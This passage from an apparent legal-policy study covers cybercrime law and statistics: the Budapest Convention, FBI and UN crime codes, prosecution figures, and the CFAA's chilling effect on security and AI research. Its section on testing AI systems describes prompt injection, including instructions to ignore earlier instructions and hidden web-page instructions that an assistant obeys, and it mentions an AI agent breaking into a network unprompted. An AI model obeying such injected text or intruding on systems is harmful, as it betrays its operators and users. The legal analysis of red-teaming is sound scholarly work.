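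The changes in the last few months of drafting mostly made the offences harder to prove. The Council of Europe's *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime* (November 2000) did not yet let countries require serious harm for data interference. Its fraud article required only an intent to gain an economic benefit without right, while the final one requires a fraudulent or dishonest intent. The explanatory report mentions programs that compare prices across shopping sites, which can take business from a shop even though their operators are not dishonest. The draft also made it a crime to intentionally aid an offence, and the final text added that the helper must intend the offence to happen. This protects internet companies whose networks carry a virus they do not intend to spread.

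Safeguards on police powers grew too. In the November draft, a single sentence subjected the new powers to national law, with due regard for human rights. The final Article 15 names the human rights treaties that apply and calls for judicial or other independent supervision where appropriate.

The most prominent harm left out of the convention was racist propaganda. Many delegations wanted to make it a crime, but others objected on grounds of free expression. Shave recalls that some European countries argued for leaving hate speech to a later protocol, because including it might have made it unconstitutional for the United States to join. American participation mattered a great deal because so much of the world's data was under American jurisdiction. In 2003 the Council adopted a separate protocol on racist and xenophobic acts, which is optional for parties to the convention. The decision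 depended on which countries had to be in the treaty and had little to do with how harmful the material was, which supports the view that legal categories reflect political priorities.

The drafters included copyright infringement in the treaty because copying was widespread and its growth was causing international concern, although the explanatory report acknowledges that infringement was already an offence in almost all states. Copyright owners were also useful to American officials, who, according to Stansell-Gamm, enlisted them and other groups to reassure critics and help win approval in Washington.

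The drafters dropped other proposals, including rules on encryption and a requirement that internet providers routinely store traffic records, because they could not agree on them or thought them premature. They also considered making it a crime to register a well-known name as a web address to sell the address to the name's owner, known as cyber-squatting, but decided that this was a trademark matter. They regarded good security as the most effective protection against intrusion, but the treaty does not require anyone to secure a computer.

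### Jurisdiction, extradition and evidence

A worm released in one country and opened in twenty others raises the question of which countries may prosecute. Article 22 of the Convention requires every party to be able to prosecute offences committed on its territory. According to the explanatory report, these include attacks on computers there, even if the attacker is elsewhere. Parties should also be able to prosecute offences on their ships and aircraft, and offences by their nationals abroad if the act is a crime where it happens or happens outside any state's territory. They may opt out of these additional grounds.

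Several countries will often have jurisdiction over the same attack. The convention then requires them to consult one another, but only "where appropriate", and it does not rank their claims. Brenner's article also warns that when a worm hits many countries, each may assume that another has suffered more and will prosecute, so perhaps none will.

Article 24 requires an extraditable offence to carry a maximum sentence of at least a year in both countries, unless another treaty between them sets a different threshold. The drafters added this condition because they expected some states to punish simple intrusion lightly. In Britain at the time, the maximum sentence for plain unauthorised access was six months. Under the treaty's own threshold, a hacker who had only looked around a system would not have been extraditable from Britain in 2001, even if the act was a crime in both countries.

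Many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. Under the convention, if a party refuses extradition solely because of the suspect's nationality, or because it considers that it has jurisdiction itself, the requesting country can require it to put the case before its own prosecutors. They must treat it as seriously as a comparable domestic case and report the outcome. If the convention had bound both the Philippines and the United States in 2000, de Guzman's conduct would have been a crime in both countries, and if the Philippines had refused to extradite him because of his nationality, prosecutors in Manila would still have had to decide whether to prosecute him.

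The rules on evidence depend less on the nine offences. Countries must help one another with any crime that involves electronic evidence, including a murder that the killer researched online. A state can still make some kinds of help conditional on dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries. But under Article 29, a country can ask another to have data preserved while it prepares a formal request to see it, and the second country must normally agree without applying that test.

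The explanatory report gives a practical reason for this exception. At the start of an investigation, police may know only that somebody has broken into a computer. Establishing that both countries punish the conduct can take weeks, but internet providers may, within hours or days, delete the records that would identify the intruder. The custodian keeps the data for at least 60 days and hands it over only after the formal request succeeds. A state may reserve the right to refuse preservation if it expects the later request to fail for lack of dual criminality, but only for crimes outside the convention's list. Each party must also run a contact point that other countries' police can reach at any hour.

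The drafters could not agree on when police may search computers abroad without the other country's permission. Article 32 permits police to read public data anywhere, and other data if a person with lawful authority to disclose it consents. The treaty neither authorises nor forbids other kinds of access. More than twenty years later, the American negotiator Kenneth Harris still described the wider question as unresolved.

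### Company liability under Article 12

Article 12 requires states to hold companies and other organisations liable for the nine offences, as well as individuals. Under its first paragraph, a company is liable if somebody in a leading position, such as a director, uses their authority to commit one of the offences for the company's benefit. Under the second, it is liable if a leading person's "lack of supervision or control" let someone under the company's authority commit an offence for its benefit. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative, and it does not replace the liability of the person who committed the offence.

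The second paragraph is the closest the treaty comes to punishing carelessness. According to the explanatory report, a failure to supervise includes failing to take "appropriate and reasonable measures" to prevent crimes by employees or agents, and what counts as appropriate and reasonable depends on things like the size of the business and the usual standards in its industry. Companies do not have to monitor all their employees' messages.

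Suppose a salesman at a software firm breaks into a competitor's customer list to win a contract, and his director had heard he did such things and never intervened. Under Article 12, the firm would be liable, even though the director did not order or want the break-in. If the salesman used his office computer to read his former wife's email, the firm would not be liable, because the crime did nothing for the firm. The firm would also not be liable if a stranger used its badly guarded server to attack a bank, because the stranger was not acting under its authority.

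Now suppose the firm releases an update that its managers never properly tested, and the update gets into other companies' computers and deletes their files. Nobody at the firm intended this. The lack of supervision may be far worse than in the salesman's case, but Article 12 does not require states to hold the firm liable, because no human being has committed an offence that better supervision would have prevented. States can go further in their own law. The article refers to a "natural person", so a program cannot be the offender, which limits the article's use as a model for AI law. The November 2000 draft already had almost the same wording.

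### How far national laws followed

Many more countries copied the convention's categories than joined the treaty. In 2022 the Council of Europe counted more than 125 states with offences broadly in line with the convention, and over 90 whose police and prosecutors had matching powers to gather electronic evidence. By these figures, some 35 states had created the offences without giving investigators the matching powers. A looser count on the Council of Europe's website has 158 states, about 80 per cent of the world's states, using the convention as a guide or source for their laws by June 2021. The Council of Europe promotes the treaty, and a country that used it as a guide may have changed a good deal of it.

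Membership has grown more slowly, partly because a state that is outside the Council and took no part in the negotiations can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. There were 66 parties in early 2022, the Council's website later listed 68, and more have joined since. The United States became a party in 2007 and the Philippines in 2018, almost eighteen years after the Love Bug.

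## What police counted, funded and prosecuted after 2000

Congress made hacking a federal crime in 1984, but the FBI did not approve a code for it in the national crime statistics until 2014. Until then, police mostly recorded computer crimes as something else or didn't record them. Prosecutors could already charge people with hacking during those years, so the delay helps to separate the effect of having a statistical category from the effect of having an offence.

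### How the FBI coded computer crime

The United States has collected crime figures from local police since 1929. According to the National Academies panel, for decades police forces reported every known case of a few serious offences, such as murder and burglary, but only arrests for other offences, including fraud. When one incident involved several offences, they reported only the most serious. A fraud that led to no arrest therefore added nothing to the totals, however many victims it had. This was the official format until 1 January 2021.

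Its replacement, the National Incident-Based Reporting System, had been running alongside it since the late 1980s. It accepts up to ten offences per incident and records details about the victim, the place and the offender. FBI guidance told officers to code a computer crime as the closest older offence, such as fraud or embezzlement. They could also record that the offender was suspected of using "computer equipment", in a field where the other options were alcohol and drugs. The latest manual the panel reviewed limits that option to handheld devices, and its examples are fatal crashes involving drivers who were texting.

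In 2014 the FBI director approved two new offences, hacking and identity theft, and added cyberspace to the list of places where a crime can happen. The code numbers place both offences under fraud. That suits identity theft, but it is an odd category for an intruder who looks through a hospital's records with no interest in money.

In 2022 officers rarely used the new codes. Of the 11.2 million incidents police reported that year, 121,439 listed cyberspace as the location, and fewer than 2 per cent had either that or the computer mark. About 70 per cent of the cyberspace incidents were some kind of fraud, and only 1,714 were hacking. Some entries were plainly mistakes, such as 20 cases of pickpocketing in cyberspace. Ransomware was hard to find in the figures. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America*, officers could record an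 attack as extortion in cyberspace by an offender using computer equipment, but few seemed to do so.

The hacking figure is low partly because about a third of police agencies, including those of New York and Los Angeles, sent no data in the new format. A bigger reason is probably that victims of hacking seldom go to the local police. The National Academies panel notes that someone whose card number is stolen tends to call the card company, and that a business may not go to the police because it fears for its reputation or has already told a cybersecurity agency. The police may refer victims who do approach them to a consumer organisation, which then suggests calling the police. The 1,714 cases therefore reflect who reports hacking, and to whom, more than how common it is.

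The Justice Department also runs a household survey that picks up unreported crimes. Between July 2001 and July 2004, interviewers asked about viruses, online fraud and online threats, but not how many times each had happened, and the department's annual reports on victims seem not to have used the answers. Since 2008, interviewers have asked a separate set of questions about identity theft every few years. GAO's *Cybercrime* (2023), a review of 12 federal agencies, found that the main survey still counted a threat only if the offender made it aloud and face to face, so it would not have counted death threats sent by email.

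### The United Nations classification

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime published a classification of all crime in 2015, for countries to use in their statistics. As the National Academies panel describes it, the only computer crimes with their own codes are offences against computer systems, which cover unlawful access, interference and interception. Every other computer crime keeps its ordinary code, and a tag, "Cy", marks it as related to cybercrime. Online fraud, for example, is coded as fraud and counts as cybercrime only if somebody records the tag. If a country's police skip the tag, its cybercrime statistics would show hacking but almost no online fraud.

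The UN put its codes for computer crimes under acts against public safety and state security. In 2016 an earlier National Academies panel, assigned to classify all American crime, borrowed the codes but moved them to crimes against property. The FBI counts hacking as a kind of fraud. These choices don't change what a prosecutor can charge, but they could affect which officials regard hacking as their responsibility.

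### The Better Cybercrime Metrics Act and the 2025 taxonomy

In March 2022 Congress told the FBI to create a statistical category for cybercrimes against individuals. The Better Cybercrime Metrics Act, which became law on 5 May 2022, extended this to crimes against businesses. It gave the Justice Department 90 days to commission a taxonomy of cybercrime types and two years to add a cybercrime category to the incident system. Congress also authorised $2 million for new questions in the household survey.

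When GAO reported the following year, the 12 agencies it reviewed still had no common definition of cybercrime, and seven said this got in the way of shared measures. The Secret Service sorted its investigations into 11 main types, six of them cyber, while the Drug Enforcement Administration had no field for cybercrime and relied on agents to mention the internet in their notes. Several agencies filed cases by the law the offender broke, which works badly for cybercrime because people usually recognise it by the technique. The Justice Department's computer crime section regards any case under the CFAA as a possible cybercrime, but a prosecutor may charge the same scheme as wire fraud, the federal offence of fraud by electronic communication, so the choice of charge can decide whether a case counts as cybercrime.

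In April 2023, about eight months after the deadline, the Justice Department still had not signed the agreement for the taxonomy. The National Academies published the taxonomy in April 2025, almost a year after the FBI's deadline for finishing the category it was meant to inform. The taxonomy has six classes: attacks on machines, data or systems; fraud and other acts against property; non-sexual acts against individuals; sexual acts against individuals; acts against groups; and crimes in which the technology was incidental. The first two have subdivisions, including ransomware and identity theft.

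The panel advised the FBI to use these classes as a flag on ordinary offences rather than as a separate list of crimes. Under its National Academies definitions, police would record a ransomware attack on a hospital as extortion and flag it as ransomware. They would not have to choose between calling it extortion and calling it a computer crime. The panel wanted the flag to eventually become a compulsory field for every incident.

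The National Academies panel politely disagreed with Congress. It concluded that cybercrime was too broad to measure well by adding one category, and that analysts would have to combine police data with surveys, complaints from the public and reports from companies. Even if police flagged every cybercrime correctly, someone would still have to decide what to count. The hospital attack might have one victim, hundreds if the count includes everybody with a locked computer, or thousands if it includes patients who missed treatment.

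The panel also expected resistance from police forces, which worry that a new category will make crime seem to rise and leave them with cases they cannot solve. It suggested a special code for closing cybercrime cases, so that nobody would blame local police for them. A new category might therefore affect recorded crime less than its designers hope, because the police who record crimes have an interest in not using it.

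The FBI's crime reporting system changes slowly. In June 2021 its advisers recommended a code to record that an offender had used a stolen gun. According to the FBI's *UCR Program Quarterly* (2025), a newsletter for police forces, the code appeared in the June 2025 specifications, which states have until 2029 to adopt. The advisers have since recommended a five-year pause on new proposals, except for changes that Congress requires. The newsletter's account of the 2025 changes includes a new code for drones but no cybercrime category.

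Fuller (2025) mentions in the National Academies' press release, *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data*, that AI could create a need for new offences. The taxonomy does not yet provide for autonomous misbehaviour. Its unlawful access class covers "malicious cyberactivity intended to obtain access", and the panel distinguished cybercrime from security incidents caused by error. If an AI agent broke into a company's network without any person intending it to, the police would probably have no offence to record.

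### Losses and prosecutions

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the public. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, up from 859,532 the year before. Reported losses grew by about a quarter, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026), and fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of them, or roughly 85 per cent. An IC3 leaflet lists investment fraud as the costliest type, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying them, at $3 billion. Data breaches at organisations cost $435 million, and ransomware isn't among the ten costliest types. Companies have reasons not to report intrusions, so hacking's true share of losses is probably higher.

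Federal prosecutions follow a very different pattern. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Commenced (Excluding Transfers), by Offense* counts the people prosecutors charged in each year ending 30 September.

| Offence | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer offences | 69 | 55 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| Sexually explicit material | 1,430 | 1,417 | 1,311 | 1,454 | 1,592 |
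| Wire fraud | 484 | 569 | 742 | 631 | 607 |
| Fraud attempts and conspiracies | 1,983 | 1,661 | 1,675 | 1,842 | 1,999 |
| Copyright | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Illegal re-entry by a foreigner | 13,709 | 13,821 | 14,233 | 20,200 | 27,369 |
| All federal defendants | 74,328 | 68,315 | 66,027 | 69,673 | 79,029 |

Over the five years, federal prosecutors charged 301 people with computer offences and about 24 times as many, 7,204, with offences involving sexually explicit material, mostly images of child abuse. Dollar losses are a poor guide to how many child abuse cases there should be, because money cannot measure the harm to the children. But if losses had guided other cybercrime enforcement, online fraud cases would probably have grown along with complaints. Instead, the number of wire fraud defendants fell slightly in both 2024 and 2025.

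The court table sorts computer offences under fraud, as the FBI does, and lists each defendant only once. A hacker charged mainly with wire fraud may be in the wire fraud row, so the 301 is an undercount of hackers. Counts of the same offence also vary widely between sources. TRAC, a research group that obtains Justice Department records, reports in *Prosecutions for 2025* that wire fraud was the lead charge in 1,442 prosecutions in the 2024 fiscal year, more than twice the courts' 631 defendants. The most likely reason is that the courts list many conspiracies to commit fraud separately. Such differences are too small to explain the gap between child abuse cases and hacking cases, but a change of about a hundred in the fraud figures may mean very little.

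### Reasons for the gap

Gaps in criminal law can't explain much of this, because fraud was a crime long before computers and prosecutors have had a federal hacking offence since 1984. The categories used in crime statistics don't explain it well either. The FBI's new hacking code became part of the only official format for crime statistics in 2021, and federal computer prosecutions then fell for three years. They more than doubled in 2025, but the rise was 50 people, which a few cases with many defendants could explain.

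Illegal re-entry is a useful comparison because it is an old offence with an unambiguous definition. The number of defendants almost doubled in two years, from 14,233 to 27,369, as the government's immigration policy changed. Prosecutors did not need a new legal category to bring the additional cases. Each U.S. Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor in a district, has wide discretion over how to use staff, according to the Justice Department's *United States Attorneys' Annual Statistical Report*. This fits Stuntz's argument that criminal statutes mostly give prosecutors options.

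Copyright is an even clearer example of a rarely used category. The Budapest Convention includes infringement, but federal prosecutors charged only 13 people under that heading in five years. Copyright owners can sue for damages, so they may not need prosecutors. Federal law also allows charges against corporations, but TRAC found that only 44 of the 4,332 white-collar prosecutions in the 2024 fiscal year were against them, so prosecutors may not often use company liability to control AI developers.

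Offenders abroad are probably a large part of the explanation for fraud and hacking, and a better statistical code would not make them easier to catch. GAO points out that cybercriminals can attack many people at once from a distance and easily stay anonymous. A fraud victim in Ohio may have lost money to someone in a country that won't extradite, and foreign records may be gone by the time investigators ask for them.

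Child abuse images also cross borders, so distance alone doesn't account for the contrast. A likely reason is that the law punishes possession. A person who downloads the images in Ohio commits an offence in Ohio, and the evidence is often on a computer in that person's home. Police can bring a case without finding whoever made the images. Fraud has no equivalent, because the people at the American end of an online scam are mostly its victims, apart from those who help move the money. The wording of the offence matters here because it puts an offender within reach of the police, not because it draws their attention to a harm.

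Weak evidence is harder to assess as an explanation, because prosecutors tend not to bring weak cases. Of the 73,693 federal defendants whose cases ended in the 2025 fiscal year, the Justice Department counted 69,240 as guilty, about 94 per cent, and 176 as not guilty. Either poor evidence or little interest among prosecutors would therefore lead to few hacking prosecutions. The number of cases prosecutors turned down, and their reasons, would be a better test than the number they brought.

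Small individual losses seem a weaker explanation for why prosecutors bring so few cases. The average loss per fraud complaint to IC3 in 2025 was about $39,000. A few very large investment losses raise that average, and many victims lose far less, but the total is not trivial and one offender may be responsible for hundreds of complaints. Small losses probably do more to stop people reporting. The household survey's possible reasons for not reporting fraud include losing too little to bother, being unable to identify the offender and doubting that the police would do anything. Small losses hinder enforcement most at the local level, where a detective may see one $300 loss and have no way of knowing that the same person defrauded a thousand others.

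### Where statistical classes probably do matter

Classification may affect how agencies organise their work. FBI agents must give each investigation a code for its general type and tags for specific threats, and GAO learned that field offices may use the totals to check whether their staffing matches their caseload. If a type of crime has its own tag, an office can use the total to argue for more staff. This is harder for a crime that agents record only in their notes, even if they know how common it is. GAO did not measure the effect of this practice, so it is unclear how many posts have depended on a tag.

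Crime categories probably also affected how local police handled cybercrime. *Cyber Classification Compendium*, an article in the magazine *The Police Chief*, compares the handling of complaints to "hot potato". Officers pass them to IC3 or file them and lose them, which the article attributes partly to national statistics not covering cybercrime. In smaller departments, what counts as cybercrime can depend on what the chief chooses to label that way. The article gives no figures, and a lack of training or staff could produce the same behaviour. Its explanation is still plausible, because officers can easily drop a complaint that has no place on the form and is unlikely to lead to an arrest.

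Canada may eventually provide better evidence of whether crime codes affect enforcement. According to the National Academies panel, its national statistics agency has begun requiring police to use a detailed list of cybercrime codes, whose main groups include malware, intrusion, fraud and the exploitation of a person. If Canadian forces start assigning more detectives to these crimes and bringing more charges, while American forces with similar problems but no such codes do not, the codes will probably be part of the reason.

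## How the access offence affected security research, 1998 to 2026

Federal prosecutors charge few people with hacking, but an offence can deter people whom nobody would charge. Security researchers look for flaws in other people's software and machines so that the owners can fix them, and they often start without asking permission. A law against causing harm would mostly not apply to this work, but a law against access without permission may. A researcher who finds and reports a hole in a hospital's server has intentionally accessed it, as a thief would, and good motives don't change that.

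Researchers also risk being sued by companies, because the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue, usually if the loss is at least $5,000. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, CFAA claims became a favoured tool in business and workplace disputes that had little to do with hacking. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that the Act has no exemption for research.

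### Terms of service

Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Some required the person to get past a technical barrier. Others thought breaking a rule in a contract or workplace policy was enough. On that broad reading, a website's owner could in effect decide which uses of the site were crimes. If the site's terms banned fake accounts, a researcher who created one to investigate the site could be committing a federal crime. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) objected that this turned breaches of private contracts into crimes.

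In 2016, a group of academics challenged the law before anyone had charged them. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictional job seekers, which would have broken the sites' terms. The Intercept, whose publisher was also a plaintiff, reported in *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016) that the challenge led the Justice Department to release its 2014 guidelines on computer crime charges. These said only that a prosecution over terms of service "may not be warranted". In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), after almost four years of litigation, a federal court in Washington held that the academics' plans would not be a crime.

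The damage offence also threatened security researchers. In 2008 three MIT students planned a talk at DEF CON, a hacker conference, about how to ride Boston's subway for free. The transit authority sued and obtained a temporary order that stopped the talk. It argued under the damage offence that speaking to an audience would be a "transmission" of information that could damage its computers. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar report in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that the judge later doubted this argument, because the neighbouring words in the statute, such as "code" and "command", are technical terms. The parties then settled, so no written opinion explains his reasoning. The damage offence does not require access, so a narrower definition of access would not have protected the students.

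### Section 1201 and its research exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so the maker of a car or a medical device could sue a researcher who got past the lock on its code. Section 1201 can apply even to research on devices that the researcher owns, which the CFAA does not restrict. A violation is also a crime if it is wilful and for commercial gain.

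Congress provided for exemptions. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests and the Librarian of Congress decides on them. Security researchers have obtained an exemption, but each one lapses unless somebody asks to renew it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that supporters of all but one existing exemption asked for renewal that year, and the Office recommended renewing all of those.

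In October 2021 the head of the Copyright Office recommended a definition of good-faith security research that has since spread well beyond copyright. Under this definition, the researcher must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Unlike the access offence, the definition takes purpose and harm into account.

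### *Van Buren*

The case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, settled part of the argument over terms of service. Van Buren asked an acquaintance for a loan, and the man secretly recorded him and complained to the sheriff's office. The FBI then arranged for the acquaintance to offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own login, although his training had made clear that the database was only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

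In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to reverse the conviction. Much of the opinion is about the word "so" in the CFAA, under which people exceed their access if they use it to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean in the particular circumstances, which would cover obtaining information for a purpose that an employer's policy forbids. The majority took it to mean by using a computer that the person may use. On this reading, an employee who may open a folder commits no access offence by copying a file from it for a competitor. An employee who gets into a folder they may not open does commit one, even if the personnel office would have given them the same document on paper.

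The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. A person either can or cannot enter a computer, or an area within it, and their reasons for entering don't matter. The majority noted that the government's reading would make it a crime to read the news at work or use a false name on Facebook. Liability would also depend on whether an employer had banned using the database for private purposes or had banned using information from it for private purposes, a distinction few employers would notice.

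This probably means that researchers no longer risk federal prosecution for studying the open parts of a website in breach of its rules. Getting past a login without the owner's permission is still illegal, even to show that the login is weak.

In footnote 8, the Court left open whether only technical limits count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. A writer for Lawfare found this puzzling, since the dispute had been about whether a policy mattered. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reads the footnote alongside the rest of the opinion and concludes that a company can't easily create a crime by drafting its terms cleverly. That seems the better reading. A rule that bars everyone from a particular folder, with no technical barrier to enforce it, is a harder case.

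The Court also remarked that "loss" in civil suits should mean technological harm, such as corrupted files. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, reviewed later cases and found that lower courts had adopted this view only where their own precedents were already narrow. This matters to researchers because a company may claim the cost of repairing a flaw as a loss caused by the person who reported it. On that theory, a researcher who finds a more serious flaw causes a bigger loss.

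### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted the Copyright Office's definition of good-faith security research. Under *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the chapter of the department's manual on the statute, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, such research. They must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act. The policy also partly resolves the question left open in footnote 8. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if computer code or configuration, and not just a contract, separates the part of the system that the person may use from the part they may not.

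In the announcement, the department's deputy head said the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research. If so, the policy changed the written rules more than it changed which cases prosecutors brought. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* also questioned how much would change, and noted that the policy does not affect civil liability. A company that sues can still argue that a breach of contract made the access unauthorised.

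The policy also gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, a later administration could withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors, who have hacking laws of their own. Once a company sends a clear written demand to stop and the researcher has understood it, the department will treat any further access as unauthorised. The researcher would then have to rely on the good-faith provision alone. That provision's requirement that the work be "solely" good-faith research is awkward for a consultant who publishes flaws partly to attract clients. Andrew Crocker of EFF called the policy an important step but said the statute itself was long overdue for reform, in a response reposted in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (Dissent, 2022).

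### Evidence that the law deterred research

Online archives document decades of threats by companies against researchers, but they do not show what share of researchers received threats or how many projects people abandoned.

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-Party Vulnerability Research*, published by Alexander Gamero-Garrido and colleagues in 2017, is a more systematic attempt. Albert and colleagues cite it as empirical evidence of a chilling effect. Gamero-Garrido's team asked companies for permission to test their products, and separately surveyed researchers about legal threats and how these influenced their choices. This is better evidence than a collection of anecdotes, but a company that refuses permission might never sue, and people who gave up security research because of the law are the least likely to answer a survey about it. The study supports the claim that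 legal risk worries researchers and affects some decisions, but it does not support an estimate of how many flaws went unfound.

A stronger test would compare research before and after the 2021 ruling and the 2022 policy, and check whether work on other companies' systems grew faster than work on devices that researchers own. The spread of company reward schemes for reporting flaws would complicate the comparison, because payment also attracts researchers.

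### Whether academics studied what the law named

Legal categories might also influence which crimes academics choose to study, even when they are free to study others. Phillips and colleagues offer some evidence. In June 2020 they searched Google Scholar for work on the definition and classification of cybercrime. They examined the 100 most relevant of the 38,700 results, kept 23, and added other sources that those works cited.

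The academic definitions in the review are mostly broader than the official ones. The official definitions, including the Budapest Convention's, mostly cover attacks on computers and data. One of the two most cited academic definitions, from 2000, includes activities merely "considered illicit by certain parties". The review's list contains trolling, sexting and cyberbullying alongside hacking and fraud, and the review uses the term cyberdeviance for harmful conduct that may not be criminal.

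The vocabulary shifted at about the time of the convention. A count reproduced in the review found "computer crime" 2,760 times in work from 1995 to 2000, and "cybercrime" or "cyber crime" 1,476 times. From 2001 to 2018, the one-word "cybercrime" led "computer crime" by 28,100 to 19,000. The treaty's title may have helped, but the review attributes the change to the prefix "cyber", which lost its cheerful associations and survived mainly in words for harmful things.

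The review is weak evidence of where research effort went, because it covers work about definitions and does not count studies of each crime. Academics could define cyberbullying as part of their field and still spend most of their time on hacking. A count of studies by type of crime, compared with the dates of new offences, would be more informative.

### Testing AI systems without permission

Researchers who test AI systems from outside face some of the same legal questions, and others that the CFAA's drafters had no reason to consider. A common test is prompt injection, which means writing an input that makes a language model act against its designer's wishes, for instance by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Albert and colleagues describe a typical set-up in which a filter checks the user's text, the application adds hidden instructions, the model produces an answer, and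 another filter checks the answer.

A tester who gets into a model with no account and no permission is probably committing the ordinary access offence. A tester with an account is already allowed in, so the question is whether the hidden instructions, or the private data the company trained the model on, are a separate area with its own gate. Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for both answers. Some passages treat access as entering an area, and on that reading someone who only types into the permitted box has not entered anywhere else. They compare this to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information from areas that are off limits, which could cover a secret obtained through the model's answers. They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

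Other lawyers are more certain, but they disagree with each other. An article in Lawfare argues that using prompt injection to get past a restriction in code is access without authorisation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that a person who misuses a service they can lawfully access does not violate the Act. The second view fits the gates test better when a subscriber persuades a chatbot to write something its maker has banned, because the subscriber has not opened a closed folder. It is less convincing when the prompt extracts another customer's records.

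The damage offence depends on different facts. Courts have generally held that disclosing information is not damage, so a prompt that extracted a secret would not qualify, but one that disrupted the service for other users could. It is also unclear who, if anyone, commits the access offence when a tester hides instructions on a web page that somebody else's AI assistant later reads and obeys. The assistant's owner did not intend the result, and a court might not accept that the tester had accessed anything. One could argue that the tester used the assistant as a tool, but Albert and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is novel.

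### Company permission, 2024 to 2026

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws, and would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. More than 350 other researchers and experts signed a letter in support. This kind of solution is possible because the access offence applies only to unauthorised access, and a company can authorise access to its own systems.

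The group reported that, to its knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Members and their colleagues also described people waiting to see what happened to others before starting, and choosing harmless tests over more revealing ones. These descriptions came from informal discussions, and the group called its sample imperfect because it left out people whom the risks had already deterred. That omission could understate the problem, but the participants were also campaigning for protection, which could lead them to overstate it.

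They also found that most outside testing focused on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test on their own machines without risking an account. OpenAI's popularity and performance drew researchers too, but the pattern still suggests that permission influenced which systems outsiders examined.

Several companies already had safe harbours for security research, though these mostly covered traditional problems such as break-ins to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. The Justice Department's policy also covers only security research, and a tester who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women has found a serious fault, but probably not a "security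 flaw". *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) similarly criticised Congress for encouraging protection for security research but not for AI safety research.

Researchers tried to close this gap through section 1201. A petition asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the federal telecommunications agency said it would support such an exemption. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of the research. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the office nevertheless recommended refusal, because the obstacle was the companies' terms of service and their control of accounts, and the research did not appear to involve section 1201. This gives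 researchers some reassurance about copyright law, although a court could disagree, but it does not help those whose accounts companies have closed.

A company can also describe testing as hacking without bringing a hacking claim. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by the New York Times and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms.

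More companies put their permission in writing in 2025 and 2026. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour policy in February 2025 that copies the Justice Department's definition almost word for word, but drops "correction" from the permitted purposes and adds IBM to the parties that research must not harm. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for testing AI systems in good faith. CyberScoop reported that it was meant to build on the 2022 policy and cover AI safety and unintended behaviour that could affect security. The framework is voluntary, so it does not help researchers test a company that has declined to adopt it, perhaps because the company has something to hide. It also cannot protect anyone from criminal liability for a test's output, for example if an image generator produces pictures that are illegal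 to make.

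## Intimate image abuse before and after it had a category, 2010 to 2026

The access offence can catch researchers who do no harm, but it often didn't cover intimate image abuse, which means sharing nude or sexual images of someone without their consent. This abuse did serious harm, but the person responsible often hadn't broken into anything. It was already common online in the early 2010s, when very few legislatures had made it a crime. American states, the British Parliament and the U.S. Congress have since passed a series of laws against it, so its history can help show the effect of a new legal category.

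### Why the older offences did not fit

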